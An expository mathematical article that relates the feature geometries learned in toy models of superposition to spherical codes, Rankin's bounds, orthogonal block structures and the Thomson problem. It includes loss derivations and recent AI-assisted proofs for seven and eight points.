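# Frame theory, spherical codes and uniform polytopes in toy models of superposition

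## The toy model and the shapes it learns

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of numbers, and a layer with m numbers has m dimensions. Researchers who try to interpret networks often treat this list as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, and its presence shifts the list along a particular direction in the layer's space. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so a layer that represents more than m features has to use directions that are not all perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it is one explanation of why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to interpret.

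In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. The learned feature directions pointed to the corners of triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, or formed opposite pairs. Mathematicians had studied such arrangements long before. Work on spherical codes concerns points placed as far apart as possible on a sphere, and frame theory concerns sets of vectors that outnumber the dimensions of their space but are spread evenly through it.

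### The model and its data

The input is a vector x of n numbers, each of which is one feature. The data are synthetic, so the features are known in advance, unlike those of a real network. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1. A feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, the density. In the basic set-up, the features are independent. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution arbitrary and think an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

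A matrix W with m rows and n columns, m smaller than n, compresses the input to a hidden vector h = Wx. Column i of W is the representation vector w_i, the direction that stores feature i. The transpose of the same matrix reads the features back out, a bias b shifts each output, and a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) finishes the job:

x′ = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between input and output. Each feature's error carries a weight I_i, its importance:

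L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)^2

The n-by-n Gram matrix W^T W contains all the geometry. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product w_i·w_j. A diagonal entry is a vector's squared length and sets how strongly a feature contributes to its own output. An off-diagonal entry sets how much one active feature leaks into another's output. This interference can be positive or negative. Rotating all the vectors together changes neither the Gram matrix nor the output, so only their relative positions matter.

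Ideally W^T W would be the identity matrix, but it cannot be, because its rank is at most m, the number of rows in W.

### Why the ReLU matters

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the loss then has, up to a constant, two parts:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖^2)^2 + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i·w_j)^2

The first sum measures the loss from leaving features out, and the second measures the loss from interference. With two equally important features and one dimension, storing one and dropping the other gives a total loss of 1. Storing both as +1 and −1 reduces the first sum to zero but raises the second to 2. The best compromise shrinks both vectors to a squared length of 1/2, which gives a total of 1 again, no better than storing one feature. More generally, with n equally important features and m dimensions, no choice of W brings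 the total below n − m, and storing m features as perpendicular unit vectors while dropping the rest achieves that minimum. When importances differ, the linear model keeps the m most important features, much as principal component analysis (the standard method of keeping the directions of greatest variance) would. Sparsity does not affect this outcome.

Adding the ReLU makes the same pair of opposite vectors a good code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for features that are either 0 or 1. The hidden number is h = x_1 − x_2, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, its output is 1 and the ReLU changes the other output from −1 to 0. The model fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. The expected error is 2p^2, compared with p for storing one feature and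 always outputting 0 for the other, so storing both gives a lower error whenever p is below 1/2. As p shrinks, the share of each feature's variance that the model recovers approaches 1. A linear readout of the same hidden number recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however sparse the data, which is another form of the tie described in the previous paragraph.

Three features in a plane behave similarly. Unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise inner products of −1/2. A lone feature of size t produces t at its own output and −t/2 at the other two, and the ReLU removes both negatives, so recovery is exact. The trouble again comes from features that are active together. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* with three vectors that represent red, green and blue. A dark red with components (1/3,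 0, 0) and a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three components are ever active, each point corresponds to only one colour. Even then, the toy model's readout with zero bias doesn't always recover the colour correctly. For example, red and green both at full strength come back at half strength.

In an early demonstration of this transition, Elhage and colleagues trained models to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The model trained on dense data stored only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, the model stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

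### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

The clearest evidence about shape comes from models in which all features are alike. Elhage and colleagues set n = 400 and m = 30, gave every feature importance 1, and varied only the sparsity between models.

"Toy Models of Superposition" first estimates how many features each model learned. A learned feature has a squared length near 1 and an ignored one has a squared length near 0, so the sum of all squared entries of W, ‖W‖^2, is roughly the number of learned features. The ratio m/‖W‖^2 is then the number of dimensions per learned feature. This ratio falls as the data become sparser and more features fit, but it plateaus at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsities, at 1/2.

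On the second plateau, ‖W‖^2 is 60. Inspection of the weights showed that this is because the learned features come in digons, or antipodal pairs, in which each vector is the exact negative of the other. Thirty dimensions hold thirty digons, so the model learns 60 features and does not learn the other 340. According to Elhage and colleagues, the number of available features, n, has no effect once it is much larger than m, and doubling m doubles the number of features learned.

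An average of 1/2 can hide a mixture, so they also defined a quantity for each feature separately. The feature dimensionality D_i is the fraction of a dimension that feature i gets:

D_i = ‖w_i‖^4 / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)^2

The sum runs over all features, including i. (The original formula divides the numerator and denominator by ‖w_i‖^2. Shi and colleagues point out that D_i is the same quantity as the "capacity" of Scherlis and colleagues, who studied a related model in the same year.) A feature perpendicular to every other has D_i = 1, and overlap of either sign lowers the value. Multiplying all the vectors by a common factor does not change D_i, which is convenient because the vectors of a trained pentagon do not have length exactly 1.

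In a digon of unit vectors, each vector has inner product 1 with itself and −1 with its partner, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. Both figures are simplices, sets of k + 1 equally spaced vectors in k dimensions, for which D_i = k/(k + 1). For the tetrahedron, k = 3 and D_i = 3/4.

When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature in every model, the points clustered on a few horizontal lines, at fractions that match the shapes in the table below. The last column gives the calculated number of features that thirty dimensions would hold if the model used only that shape.

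| Shape | Dimensions | Features | Inner products with the other members | D_i | Features in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | −1/3 (three times) | 3/4 | 40 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | −1/2 (twice) | 2/3 | 45 |
| Digon | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 | 75 |
| Square antiprism | 3 | 8 | 0.33 (twice), −0.33, 0.14 (twice), −0.80 (twice) | 3/8 | 80 |

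The square antiprism is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. The pentagon and the antiprism are the only shapes in the table with positive inner products, which a ReLU does not remove on its own.

Another line, at 0, represents features that the model did not learn. There is no line at 1, even though the average stays at that value. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the dense data at that end of the plot. When features are dense and all alike, any thirty perpendicular directions in input space work equally well, so training does not favor thirty that coincide with single features.

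The sum of the D_i cannot exceed m. Elhage and colleagues noticed that it comes close to m when the features seem well packed. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, have since found the same across 3,200 training runs with n = 1,024 and other values of m.

### Uniform polytopes and orthogonal blocks

A polytope is the general term for polygons, polyhedra and their counterparts in higher dimensions. In the strict sense, a three-dimensional polytope is uniform if its faces are regular polygons and some symmetry carries any corner to any other; in higher dimensions, the facets must themselves be uniform. Elhage and colleagues use the word more loosely, for figures whose corners all have the same surroundings. This condition matters here because features with the same surroundings have the same D_i and so produce a single line on the plot. The looser sense also fits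 the antiprism better, because the antiprism with a D_i of 3/8 is the turned cube, which is not strictly uniform. The strictly uniform antiprism, with all edges equal, is a little flatter and has a D_i of about 0.366.

Several of the learned shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the problem of finding the lowest-energy arrangement of equal charges on a sphere. Four charges form a tetrahedron and eight form a square antiprism. The resemblance comes from the training loss, but showing this takes a separate derivation. The comparison is harder to make for five charges, which form a triangular bipyramid, with three points in a triangle around the equator and one at each pole. This shape is not uniform, because a pole and a point on the equator have different neighbours. If five features split three dimensions evenly, each would have D_i = 3/5, but the plot has no line at that value.

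It has points at 2/3 and 1/2 instead, and the formula for D_i explains why. The polar vectors are perpendicular to the equatorial plane, so they add nothing to the denominator for a feature on the equator, which has the same value as in a triangle, 2/3. A polar feature overlaps only with its opposite, so it has the value of a digon, 1/2. The bipyramid is therefore a triangle and a digon in orthogonal subspaces, and its values add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the full three dimensions.

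An orthogonal block is a group of features whose vectors are perpendicular to those of every other group. Elhage and colleagues call it a tegum factor, after the tegum product, the operation that builds a polytope from smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. If the features are numbered block by block, the Gram matrix has a square of nonzero entries for each block along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The bipyramid has a three-by-three square for the triangle and a two-by-two square for the digon. When the vectors of a block have equal length and evenly fill the subspace they span, Ivanov and colleagues show that D_i is the number of dimensions in that subspace divided by the number of features in the block.

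A feature's dimensionality therefore depends on its block, whatever larger figure the blocks form. A pentagonal bipyramid combines a pentagon and a digon, so five features have dimensionality 2/5 and two have 1/2, whereas an even split of three dimensions among seven features would give each 3/7. An octahedron is three digons at right angles, so each of its six features has dimensionality 1/2, the same as under an even split.

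A block structure divides the features into groups, with each feature perpendicular to every feature outside its group. Having many perpendicular pairs is not enough to create one. In the discussion under Jermyn's *Toy Models and Tegum Products* (2022), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives the example of eight vectors spaced evenly around a plane. Each is perpendicular to two others, but the eight cannot be divided into mutually perpendicular groups. A block structure can remove nearly all interference. The 60 features of the digon plateau form 1,770 pairs, and only 30 of those pairs interfere, but the interference within each of the 30 is as large as it can be. Jermyn argues that whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how steeply the loss rises with the size of an overlap.

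Blocks may also explain why a thirty-dimensional space contains familiar low-dimensional figures. Elhage and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that good packings in high dimensions are often products of one-, two- and three-dimensional ones.

### How firm the result is

Several outside researchers repeated parts of the work before publication, using their own code and only an early draft, and Elhage and colleagues printed their comments with the paper. Three of the replications concern the shapes. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the geometry plot for uniform features, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained similar plots of feature dimensionality. Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, trained very small models and got results consistent with these. Tom McGrath of DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of the University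 of Tübingen confirmed other experiments, so their results support the basic model more than the list of polytopes. A 2024 code companion, also titled *Toy Models of Superposition*, replicated every plot in the original.

It is therefore about as well established as a result of this kind can be that the small model learns these shapes. It is less clear how much the shapes depend on the model's details. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the structure seems "too elegant to be true" and saw a good chance that it was partly specific to their set-up. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the shapes are often cleaner when more features share the space, especially on very sparse data, and when training runs longer. The shapes also depend on the objective. Shi and colleagues note that the quadratic objective of Scherlis and colleagues favours one large block in cases where the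 ReLU model forms many small polytopes.

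## From the training loss to a packing problem

The training loss measures only reconstruction error, so it can favor one polytope over another only through how that error depends on the inner products between representation vectors. This dependence takes a few lines to derive for the linear model. The ReLU model takes longer because a ReLU treats positive and negative inner products differently, and this asymmetry largely determines which geometry problem the model solves.

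### Feature benefit and interference

Take the linear readout x′ = W^T W x and suppose, for now, that the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. The error at output j is

x_j − x′_j = (1 − ‖w_j‖^2) x_j − Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j) x_i

When this is squared and averaged, the products of different features average to zero, leaving (1 − ‖w_j‖^2)^2 + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)^2. Weighting the result by I_j and summing over all outputs gives the two-part loss of the previous section. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first part feature benefit, since it measures what the model gains by representing a feature, and the second part interference.

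If every vector has length 1, the first part is zero and only the arrangement matters. The interference part squares each inner product, so −0.5 adds as much to the loss as 0.5. A linear model never gains by storing more than m features, so this term never shapes a superposed arrangement in a linear model. Some nonlinear models also penalize positive and negative inner products equally, but do gain from superposition.

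### Grouping inputs by the number of active features

With a ReLU, the average is harder to take, because the whole input determines which outputs the ReLU sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the inputs by how many features are active. The probability that a particular set of k features is active and all the others are zero is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), so

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p^2 (1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + …

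Here L_k is the expected error when exactly k features are active, added up over all sets of k features. As p approaches zero, the first terms dominate. L_0 is the loss on a blank input. It equals Σ_i ReLU(b_i)^2 when all importances are 1, so it penalizes positive biases and does not involve the vectors at all. The geometry enters with the one-active term:

L_1 = Σ_i ∫ I_i (x − ReLU(‖w_i‖^2 x + b_i))^2 dx + Σ_{i≠j} ∫ I_j ReLU((w_i·w_j) x + b_j)^2 dx

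Both integrals run over strengths x from 0 to 1. The first sum is again feature benefit, which measures how well an active feature is reconstructed at its own output. The second is interference, the false signal that feature i produces at the output of an inactive feature j when only i is active.

Now set every importance to 1, every bias to 0 and the length of every learned vector to 1. The first sum vanishes for the learned features. In the second, x is never negative, so it can move outside the ReLU, and the average of x^2 is 1/3:

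L_1 = (1/3) Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(w_i·w_j)^2

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair counts twice, once for each feature that might be active alone. Every feature the model leaves out adds 1/3.

Negative inner products have dropped out because the ReLU removes their effect, as it did in the digon and the triangle, so negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. Digons, triangles, tetrahedra and all other arrangements in which no two vectors form an acute angle have L_1 = 0, so the one-active term doesn't favor any of them over the others. The remaining problem is to place points on a sphere, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a generalized Thomson problem with a slightly unusual energy function. The function is unusual partly because points stop repelling each other once they are at least 90 degrees apart.

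The pentagon is the simplest learned shape for which L_1 is not zero. Neighbouring vectors have an inner product of 0.31, and there are ten ordered pairs of neighbours, so L_1 is 0.318. The obvious alternative for five features in a plane is to store four as two perpendicular digons and drop the fifth, which gives an L_1 of 0.333, only slightly worse than the pentagon. These values assume zero bias. A trained pentagon has a nonzero bias, which makes its loss much lower.

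### What the bias does

Suppose two unit vectors have a small positive inner product c, and the bias at each output is −β. When only one feature is active, with strength x, the other output is ReLU(cx − β), which stays at zero until x exceeds β/c. The bias reduces the expected loss at that output from c^2/3 to (c − β)^3/(3c), which reaches zero once β reaches c. In effect, the bias turns small positive interference into negative interference, which the ReLU removes.

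The same bias lowers the output of the active feature. A feature of strength x is reconstructed as x − β, and one weaker than β is reconstructed as zero. Longer vectors partly compensate, because a feature's contribution to its own output grows with the squared length of its vector.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain the compensation for features that are either 0 or 1. Multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies every output by α, so setting α = 1/(1 − β) restores a lone active feature from 1 − β to 1. Any set of distinct unit vectors has a largest inner product below 1, so a suitable bias and scale can bring the one-active loss L_1 to zero for every arrangement. For 0-or-1 features, the preference for one shape over another must therefore come from inputs with several active features.

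When strengths vary between 0 and 1, no rescaling can undo the subtraction at every strength, so the best length and bias are a compromise. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) solved for this compromise exactly in two dimensions, for inputs with exactly one active feature. For a square, the best length is 1 and the best bias is 0, as expected for a shape without positive interference. For a regular pentagon, they are 1.170 and −0.282, and for a regular hexagon, 1.321 and −0.618.

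For the pentagon, the squared length is 1.37, which raises the inner product between neighbours from 0.31 to 0.42. Even so, a lone feature leaks into a neighbour's output only when its strength is above 0.67, and at full strength the leak is 0.14 rather than 0.31. But the model outputs nothing for features weaker than 0.21, returns those between 0.21 and 0.76 too weakly, and slightly exaggerates the rest. The one-active loss of the five features still falls from 0.318 to 0.079.

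With six features in the plane, the bias reverses the ranking of the candidates. The table gives L_1 for each candidate. Its last column is calculated from the lengths, biases and losses of Chen and colleagues. The model always outputs zero for dropped features.

| Arrangement of six features | L_1 with unit length and zero bias | L_1 with best length and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped | 0.667 | 0.667 |
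| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 0.652 | 0.412 |
| Hexagon | 1.000 | 0.289 |

The hexagon goes from worst to best, so a prediction that leaves out the bias can get both the number of stored features and the loss wrong.

The bias also brings the problem closer to the one that coding theorists study. With zero bias, L_1 adds up the squares of all the positive inner products. Suppose instead that the bias is just strong enough to silence every leak from a lone feature. If c is the largest cosine between any two vectors, and c is positive, this takes a bias of −c‖w‖^2. A feature of strength x then comes back as ‖w‖^2 (x − c) when x is above c and as zero otherwise. Choosing the length that minimizes the squared error leaves a cost per feature of

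c^2 (3 + c)/12

This loss depends on the arrangement only through the number c. Reducing it means making the largest signed inner product between directions as small as possible, which is what a good spherical code does. For the pentagon, full silencing gives a total loss of 0.132, compared with 0.318 without a bias and 0.079 at the optimum, which lets some of the strongest leaks through. The real objective therefore lies somewhere between a sum over all the positive overlaps and a penalty on the largest one.

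For small c, the loss is about c^2/4, so it still grows with the square of the overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) also concludes that the loss from a single active feature grows as (w_i·w_j)^2, and that neither the ReLU nor the bias changes this.

### Two active features

Negative interference stops being free when both features of a pair are active. Let their strengths be x and y and their inner product −g, with unit vectors and zero bias as before. The first feature comes back as ReLU(x − gy). Its error is gy if x is larger than gy, and otherwise x, because the output cannot fall below zero. The error is thus the smaller of x and gy. When both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the average of its square is g^2/3 − g^3/6. The second feature has the same expected error, so together they cost

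g^2 (2 − g)/3

In a digon, g = 1 and the expected loss is 1/3. The model reconstructs the stronger feature as the difference between the two strengths and the weaker as zero, so both errors equal the weaker strength. The average square of that strength is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average.

In a triangle, g = 1/2 and the expected loss with two active members is 1/8. The third member adds nothing to the loss because both active members push its output below zero.

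For a positive inner product c, the model reconstructs each feature too strongly by c times the strength of the other, and the pair adds 2c^2/3 to the loss. Positive and negative inner products now both increase the loss, by nearly equal amounts when they are small in magnitude. Large negative inner products increase it less than large positive ones only because the ReLU caps the error.

A clash in a triangle adds less than half as much loss as a clash in a digon, but a triangle has three pairs that can clash. A plane can be filled with two digons or one triangle. Two digons store four features and, when p is small, add about (2/3)p^2 to the loss through clashes. One triangle adds only about (3/8)p^2, but it leaves out the fourth feature, which adds about p/3. Two digons therefore give the lower total loss on sparse data. This fits the wide range of sparsities over which the models of Elhage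 and colleagues formed digons.

Two active features can also affect a third output that should be zero. Two positive leaks add before they are squared, so two leaks of 0.3 produce a squared error of 0.36 when they occur together and a total of 0.18 when they occur separately. A negative leak can cancel a positive one. Elhage and colleagues do not write out the terms beyond L_1, but they give this compounding as a reason why a model might learn a solution in which each feature interferes with only a few others.

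### Signed or absolute inner products

The type of packing problem depends on whether the loss penalizes only positive inner products or both signs. Penalizing only positive ones leads to a spherical-code problem, in which the points should be far apart on the sphere and opposite points are as far apart as possible. If the loss penalizes both signs, the problem is line packing, and only the line through each vector matters. Two opposite vectors are then the worst possible choice because they lie on the same line.

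Minimizing the largest signed inner product and packing lines can have different solutions, as with four unit vectors in a plane. Two perpendicular digons form a square, whose largest signed inner product is 0, and no other arrangement does as well. But the square's vectors lie on only two distinct lines, so its largest absolute inner product is 1, the worst possible value for a line packing. The best line packing puts the vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, where the largest absolute inner product is 0.71. Under the ReLU loss with unit lengths and zero bias, that arrangement has L_1 = 1 and the square has L_1 = 0. With three vectors, the triangle solves both problems.

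The ReLU model with non-negative features is on the signed side as long as the one-active term dominates. Other models of superposition are on the absolute side. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, replace the ReLU with an odd power, t^q, remove the bias and let features be positive or negative with equal probability. To first order in p, and after a rescaling, training then maximizes

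2 Σ_i ‖w_i‖^(2q) − Σ_{i,j} (w_i·w_j)^(2q)

The exponent 2q is even, so the sign of an inner product has no effect. The power also shrinks small overlaps. For q = 3, an inner product of 0.1 contributes one millionth. With superposition, the best achievable reduction in loss on very sparse data with more than m^q features is of order p·m^q, compared with p·m for a linear model or for one that stores its features in perpendicular directions. The proof uses a set of m^q vectors whose absolute inner products are all close to the theoretical minimum. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds such a structured set.

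The quadratic model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) must instead predict a weighted sum of squared features using fewer squares than there are features. Its expected loss contains the term 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)^2, so positive and negative dot products both add to the loss here too. Scherlis and colleagues show that this term depends only on the vectors' lengths and each feature's share of a dimension, D_i.

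Such a loss has the same value for both arrangements of four vectors described above. In both, every D_i is 1/2 and the squared inner products between different vectors add up to 4. This helps to explain why the quadratic model forms one large, loosely structured block rather than small polytopes, since its loss is no lower for a polytope than for any other arrangement with the same lengths and the same D_i. Penalizing both signs is therefore not enough to produce well-spaced lines, because a sum of squares only requires the vectors to fill the space evenly. Spacing out the individual lines takes a higher power or a penalty on the largest overlap.

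### What the reduction assumes

Reducing the ReLU loss to a spherical-code problem requires equal lengths, independent features and extreme sparsity.

With equal lengths, feature benefit is constant and only the directions remain to be chosen. Assuming equal lengths also means taking the number of stored features as given. Solving the packing problem shows where to put five vectors in a plane, but choosing between storing five and four requires comparing the added interference with the 1/3 that dropping a feature adds to the loss. If importances differ, each inner product has its own weight in the loss, and there is no reason to expect equal lengths.

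Independence makes the probability of each set of active features a simple product. If two features often occur together, their pair should have more weight in L_2 than the expansion gives it. Correlation can even make positive interference useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes autoencoders in which much of the interference aligns with the signal and so helps reconstruction.

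Extreme sparsity is the most demanding of the three. For the one-active term to dominate, the expected number of active features, np, has to be small, and a small p doesn't guarantee that. With 400 features and p = 0.05, twenty are active on average. Orthogonal blocks relax the requirement considerably. Each output depends only on features in its own block, so the loss splits exactly into a sum over blocks, and each block has its own expansion. Then only p times the number of features in a block has to be small. In a model with thirty digons at p = 0.05, three of the sixty stored features are active on average, but both members of any given digon are active in only one input in 400. Elhage and colleagues make the same point qualitatively, saying that the one-active term matters more when each feature interferes with few others.

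On dense data, the reduction can fail even for two features in one dimension. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath calculated the exact loss for this case without a bias, integrating only over inputs for which the ReLU's argument is positive. When both features are important and sparsity is low, he found a minimum in which the two weights have the same sign and are close to 1/√2. Each output is then roughly the average of the two features, which is a reasonable guess for each when both are usually active. This solution puts both features at the same point, which a spherical code would never do.

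The sign of an overlap also matters less when many features are active at once. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained ReLU models on 10,000 features with an average of 50 active at a time. They approximate the interference at each output, which is a sum of many small contributions, as Gaussian noise with mean zero. Its variance is proportional to the number of active stored features and to the average squared overlap between vectors, so it does not depend on the signs of the overlaps. The losses predicted from this approximation closely follow those of the trained models. The packing problem, which is signed when one feature is active, is therefore much closer to an absolute one when fifty are.

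## Spreading points on a sphere: what spherical codes predict

If no two representation vectors form an acute angle, the one-active loss is zero, so it matters how many vectors can be arranged this way.

The Tammes problem asks how to place n points on an ordinary sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. It is named after a Dutch botanist who studied the pores on pollen grains, which are well spread over a sphere. In m dimensions it becomes the spherical code problem. For unit vectors, ‖x − y‖^2 = 2 − 2x·y, so moving the closest pair apart means lowering the largest inner product, c.

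### Rankin's bounds

R. A. Rankin settled the problem in 1955 for every n up to 2m, as Vahteristo (2026), in *New spherical codes by tuning an annealing solver*, recounts. The first of Rankin's two bounds takes one line. A squared length cannot be negative, so for n unit vectors

0 ≤ ‖Σ_i w_i‖^2 = n + Σ_{i≠j} w_i·w_j ≤ n + n(n − 1)c

and therefore c ≥ −1/(n − 1). Equality requires all the inner products to be the same and the vectors to add up to zero, which makes them a simplex. A simplex with n corners needs n − 1 dimensions, so m dimensions have room for one with at most m + 1 corners.

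Rankin's second bound is c ≥ 0 for n ≥ m + 2. The orthoplex reaches this bound with 2m vectors. It consists of m digons at right angles to one another, and in three dimensions it is the octahedron. Removing vectors from it cannot raise c, so the best possible c is 0 for every n from m + 2 to 2m, up from −1/m at n = m + 1.

The second bound and the limit of 2m both follow from a lemma about nonzero vectors whose pairwise inner products are all zero or negative. Such a set splits into mutually orthogonal blocks, and a block that spans d dimensions contains at most d + 1 vectors. *Log-optimal (d+2)-configurations in d-dimensions* (Dragnev and Musin, 2019) credits the classification to W. Kuperberg. *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (Cox, King and colleagues, 2020) derives it from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries. An elementary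 argument also works.

We link two vectors when their inner product is negative, and the blocks are the resulting connected groups. Vectors in different blocks have inner product zero, so the blocks are orthogonal, and it remains only to bound the size of a block. Suppose the vectors of one block satisfy a linear relation Σ a_i w_i = 0, with coefficients that are not all zero. Replacing each coefficient with its absolute value does not change the terms a_i^2 ‖w_i‖^2 in the squared length of the sum, and it cannot increase the cross terms a_i a_j (w_i·w_j), because w_i·w_j is never positive. The squared length was zero and cannot be negative, so it is still zero, and therefore Σ |a_i| w_i = 0.

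Now suppose that some vector w_k has coefficient zero. Its inner product with the sum is zero, and each term |a_i|(w_i·w_k) is zero or negative, so every term must be zero. Then w_k is orthogonal to every vector with a nonzero coefficient. The vectors with zero coefficients would therefore be disconnected from the rest, which contradicts the block being connected. Every linear relation in a block thus involves all of its vectors. A block cannot have two independent relations, since subtracting a multiple of one from the other would cancel a coefficient and leave a relation that misses a vector. With at most one relation, the block has at most one more vector than it has dimensions.

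If l blocks have their extra vector, the whole set has at most m + l vectors. Each block takes up at least one dimension, so l is at most m and the set has at most 2m vectors. Only m digons can reach this limit. More generally, storing m + k vectors requires at least k blocks that have their extra vector.

### Two features per dimension

Since the lemma allows vectors of any length, it applies directly to the toy model. A model can store up to two features per dimension with no positive interference, and it has to do so in orthogonal blocks. If the vectors of a block are evenly spread, the block is a simplex, with a feature dimensionality of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The pentagon, with 2.5 features per dimension, and the square antiprism, with about 2.7, exceed the limit, so some of their vectors must meet at acute angles.

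This lemma explains much of the list of shapes in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The lines at 1/2 and above belong to simplices, and those below 1/2 to shapes with positive interference. It also gives a reason for the long plateau at 1/2. In thirty dimensions, sixty features can avoid positive interference, but sixty-one cannot, however they are arranged. The lemma does not explain why the simplices stop at the tetrahedron, though. A simplex of five vectors in four dimensions would produce a line at 4/5, and the packing problem does not rule it out.

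### Five features in three dimensions

Below the limit, the one-active loss often doesn't determine the arrangement. Five features in three dimensions are the smallest case with a continuous range of solutions that use all the dimensions and have c = 0. Here m + k = 5, so k = 2, and by the lemma there are two blocks and an extra vector. According to Cox and colleagues, either two vectors sit at opposite poles and the other three lie on the equator, at least 90 degrees apart, or the five form an octahedron with one vertex missing. The two descriptions overlap, because sliding the equatorial vectors from 120, 120 and 120 degrees apart to 90, 90 and 180 gives the incomplete octahedron. The largest inner product and the one-active loss L_1 both stay at 0 throughout.

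Inputs with two active features must therefore decide. A pair with inner product −g adds g^2 (2 − g)/3 to the two-active loss when strengths are uniform between 0 and 1. A simplex in k dimensions has k(k + 1)/2 pairs, all with g = 1/k, so it adds

1/3 + (k − 1)/(6k^2)

The digon, with k = 1, adds exactly 1/3 to the loss, and every larger simplex adds slightly more. The triangular bipyramid (a triangle and a digon) has a loss of 3/8 + 1/3 = 0.708. The incomplete octahedron, which is two digons and a fifth feature with a dimension to itself, has a loss of 0.667. For the three points on the equator, even spacing is only a very shallow local minimum, and the loss is lowest when the gaps between them are 90, 90 and 180 degrees.

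The answer changes if an active feature always has strength 1. Each member of a clashing pair then has error g, so the pair adds 2g^2, and the simplex adds 1 + 1/k. The bipyramid's total is now 3.5, lower than the incomplete octahedron's 4. The answer changes because the ReLU caps the error. With varying strengths, the weaker feature of a clashing pair often reaches the cap, so one severe clash may add less error than three moderate ones. With equal strengths, the error stays below the cap except in a digon, where it equals the cap.

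Adjusting lengths and biases changes these totals only at order p^3, so the ranking holds when the data are sparse enough. With uniform strengths and very sparse data, a digon plus a dedicated dimension does slightly better than an equilateral triangle, contrary to a remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the triangle is optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features. Trained models did learn triangles from features with uniform strengths, so the triangles must come from something the two-active term leaves out, probably denser data.

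### The Thomson problem

The energy that the charges minimize in the Thomson problem is

E = Σ_{i<j} 1/‖x_i − x_j‖

The Thomson problem is named after the physicist J. J. Thomson, who in 1904 was trying to understand how electrons are arranged in an atom. *Polyhedra in physics, chemistry and geometry* notes that the problem he actually posed was a little different. Five charges have lower energy in the bipyramid (6.475) than in the incomplete octahedron (6.657).

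| Points | Lowest-energy arrangement | Orthogonal blocks | First proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tetrahedron | One | 1990s |
| 5 | Triangular bipyramid | Triangle and digon | 2010 |
| 6 | Octahedron | Three digons | 1990s |
| 7 | Pentagonal bipyramid | Pentagon and digon | September 2026 |
| 8 | Square antiprism | One | September 2026 |

Numerical searches had found all five arrangements long ago, but searching cannot rule out the infinitely many untested ones. Even for five charges, Schwartz (2010) needed a computer-assisted proof, given in *The 5-Electron case of Thomson's Problem*.

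The last two rows are recent, and AI did much of the work. *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) proves the case of eight points and attributes the main ideas to GPT-6 Astra. The proof replaces the energy with a polynomial in the inner product that never exceeds the energy and equals it at the antiprism's four inner products. It then shows that no eight points have a lower polynomial energy than the antiprism. This step uses constraints on triples of points, whose three inner products cannot vary independently. The proof checker Lean verified the result.

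For seven points, constraints on pairs alone give a lower bound about 0.4 percent below the true energy, which is too low to prove the minimum. WATTBA's *Tien AI-agents leveren in vijftien uur een computerbewijs voor een puzzel* (2026), a Dutch news report, says that Hung Tran of Vals AI set ten agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 to work on the problem. In about fifteen hours they produced a 17,895-line Lean proof that the pentagonal bipyramid is the only minimum. Shen's *On the Seven-particle Clusters of Lennard-Jones and Thomson* (2026) followed in November with another AI-assisted proof. The Thomson problem now has proved solutions for every number of points from two to eight and, from an older result, for twelve.

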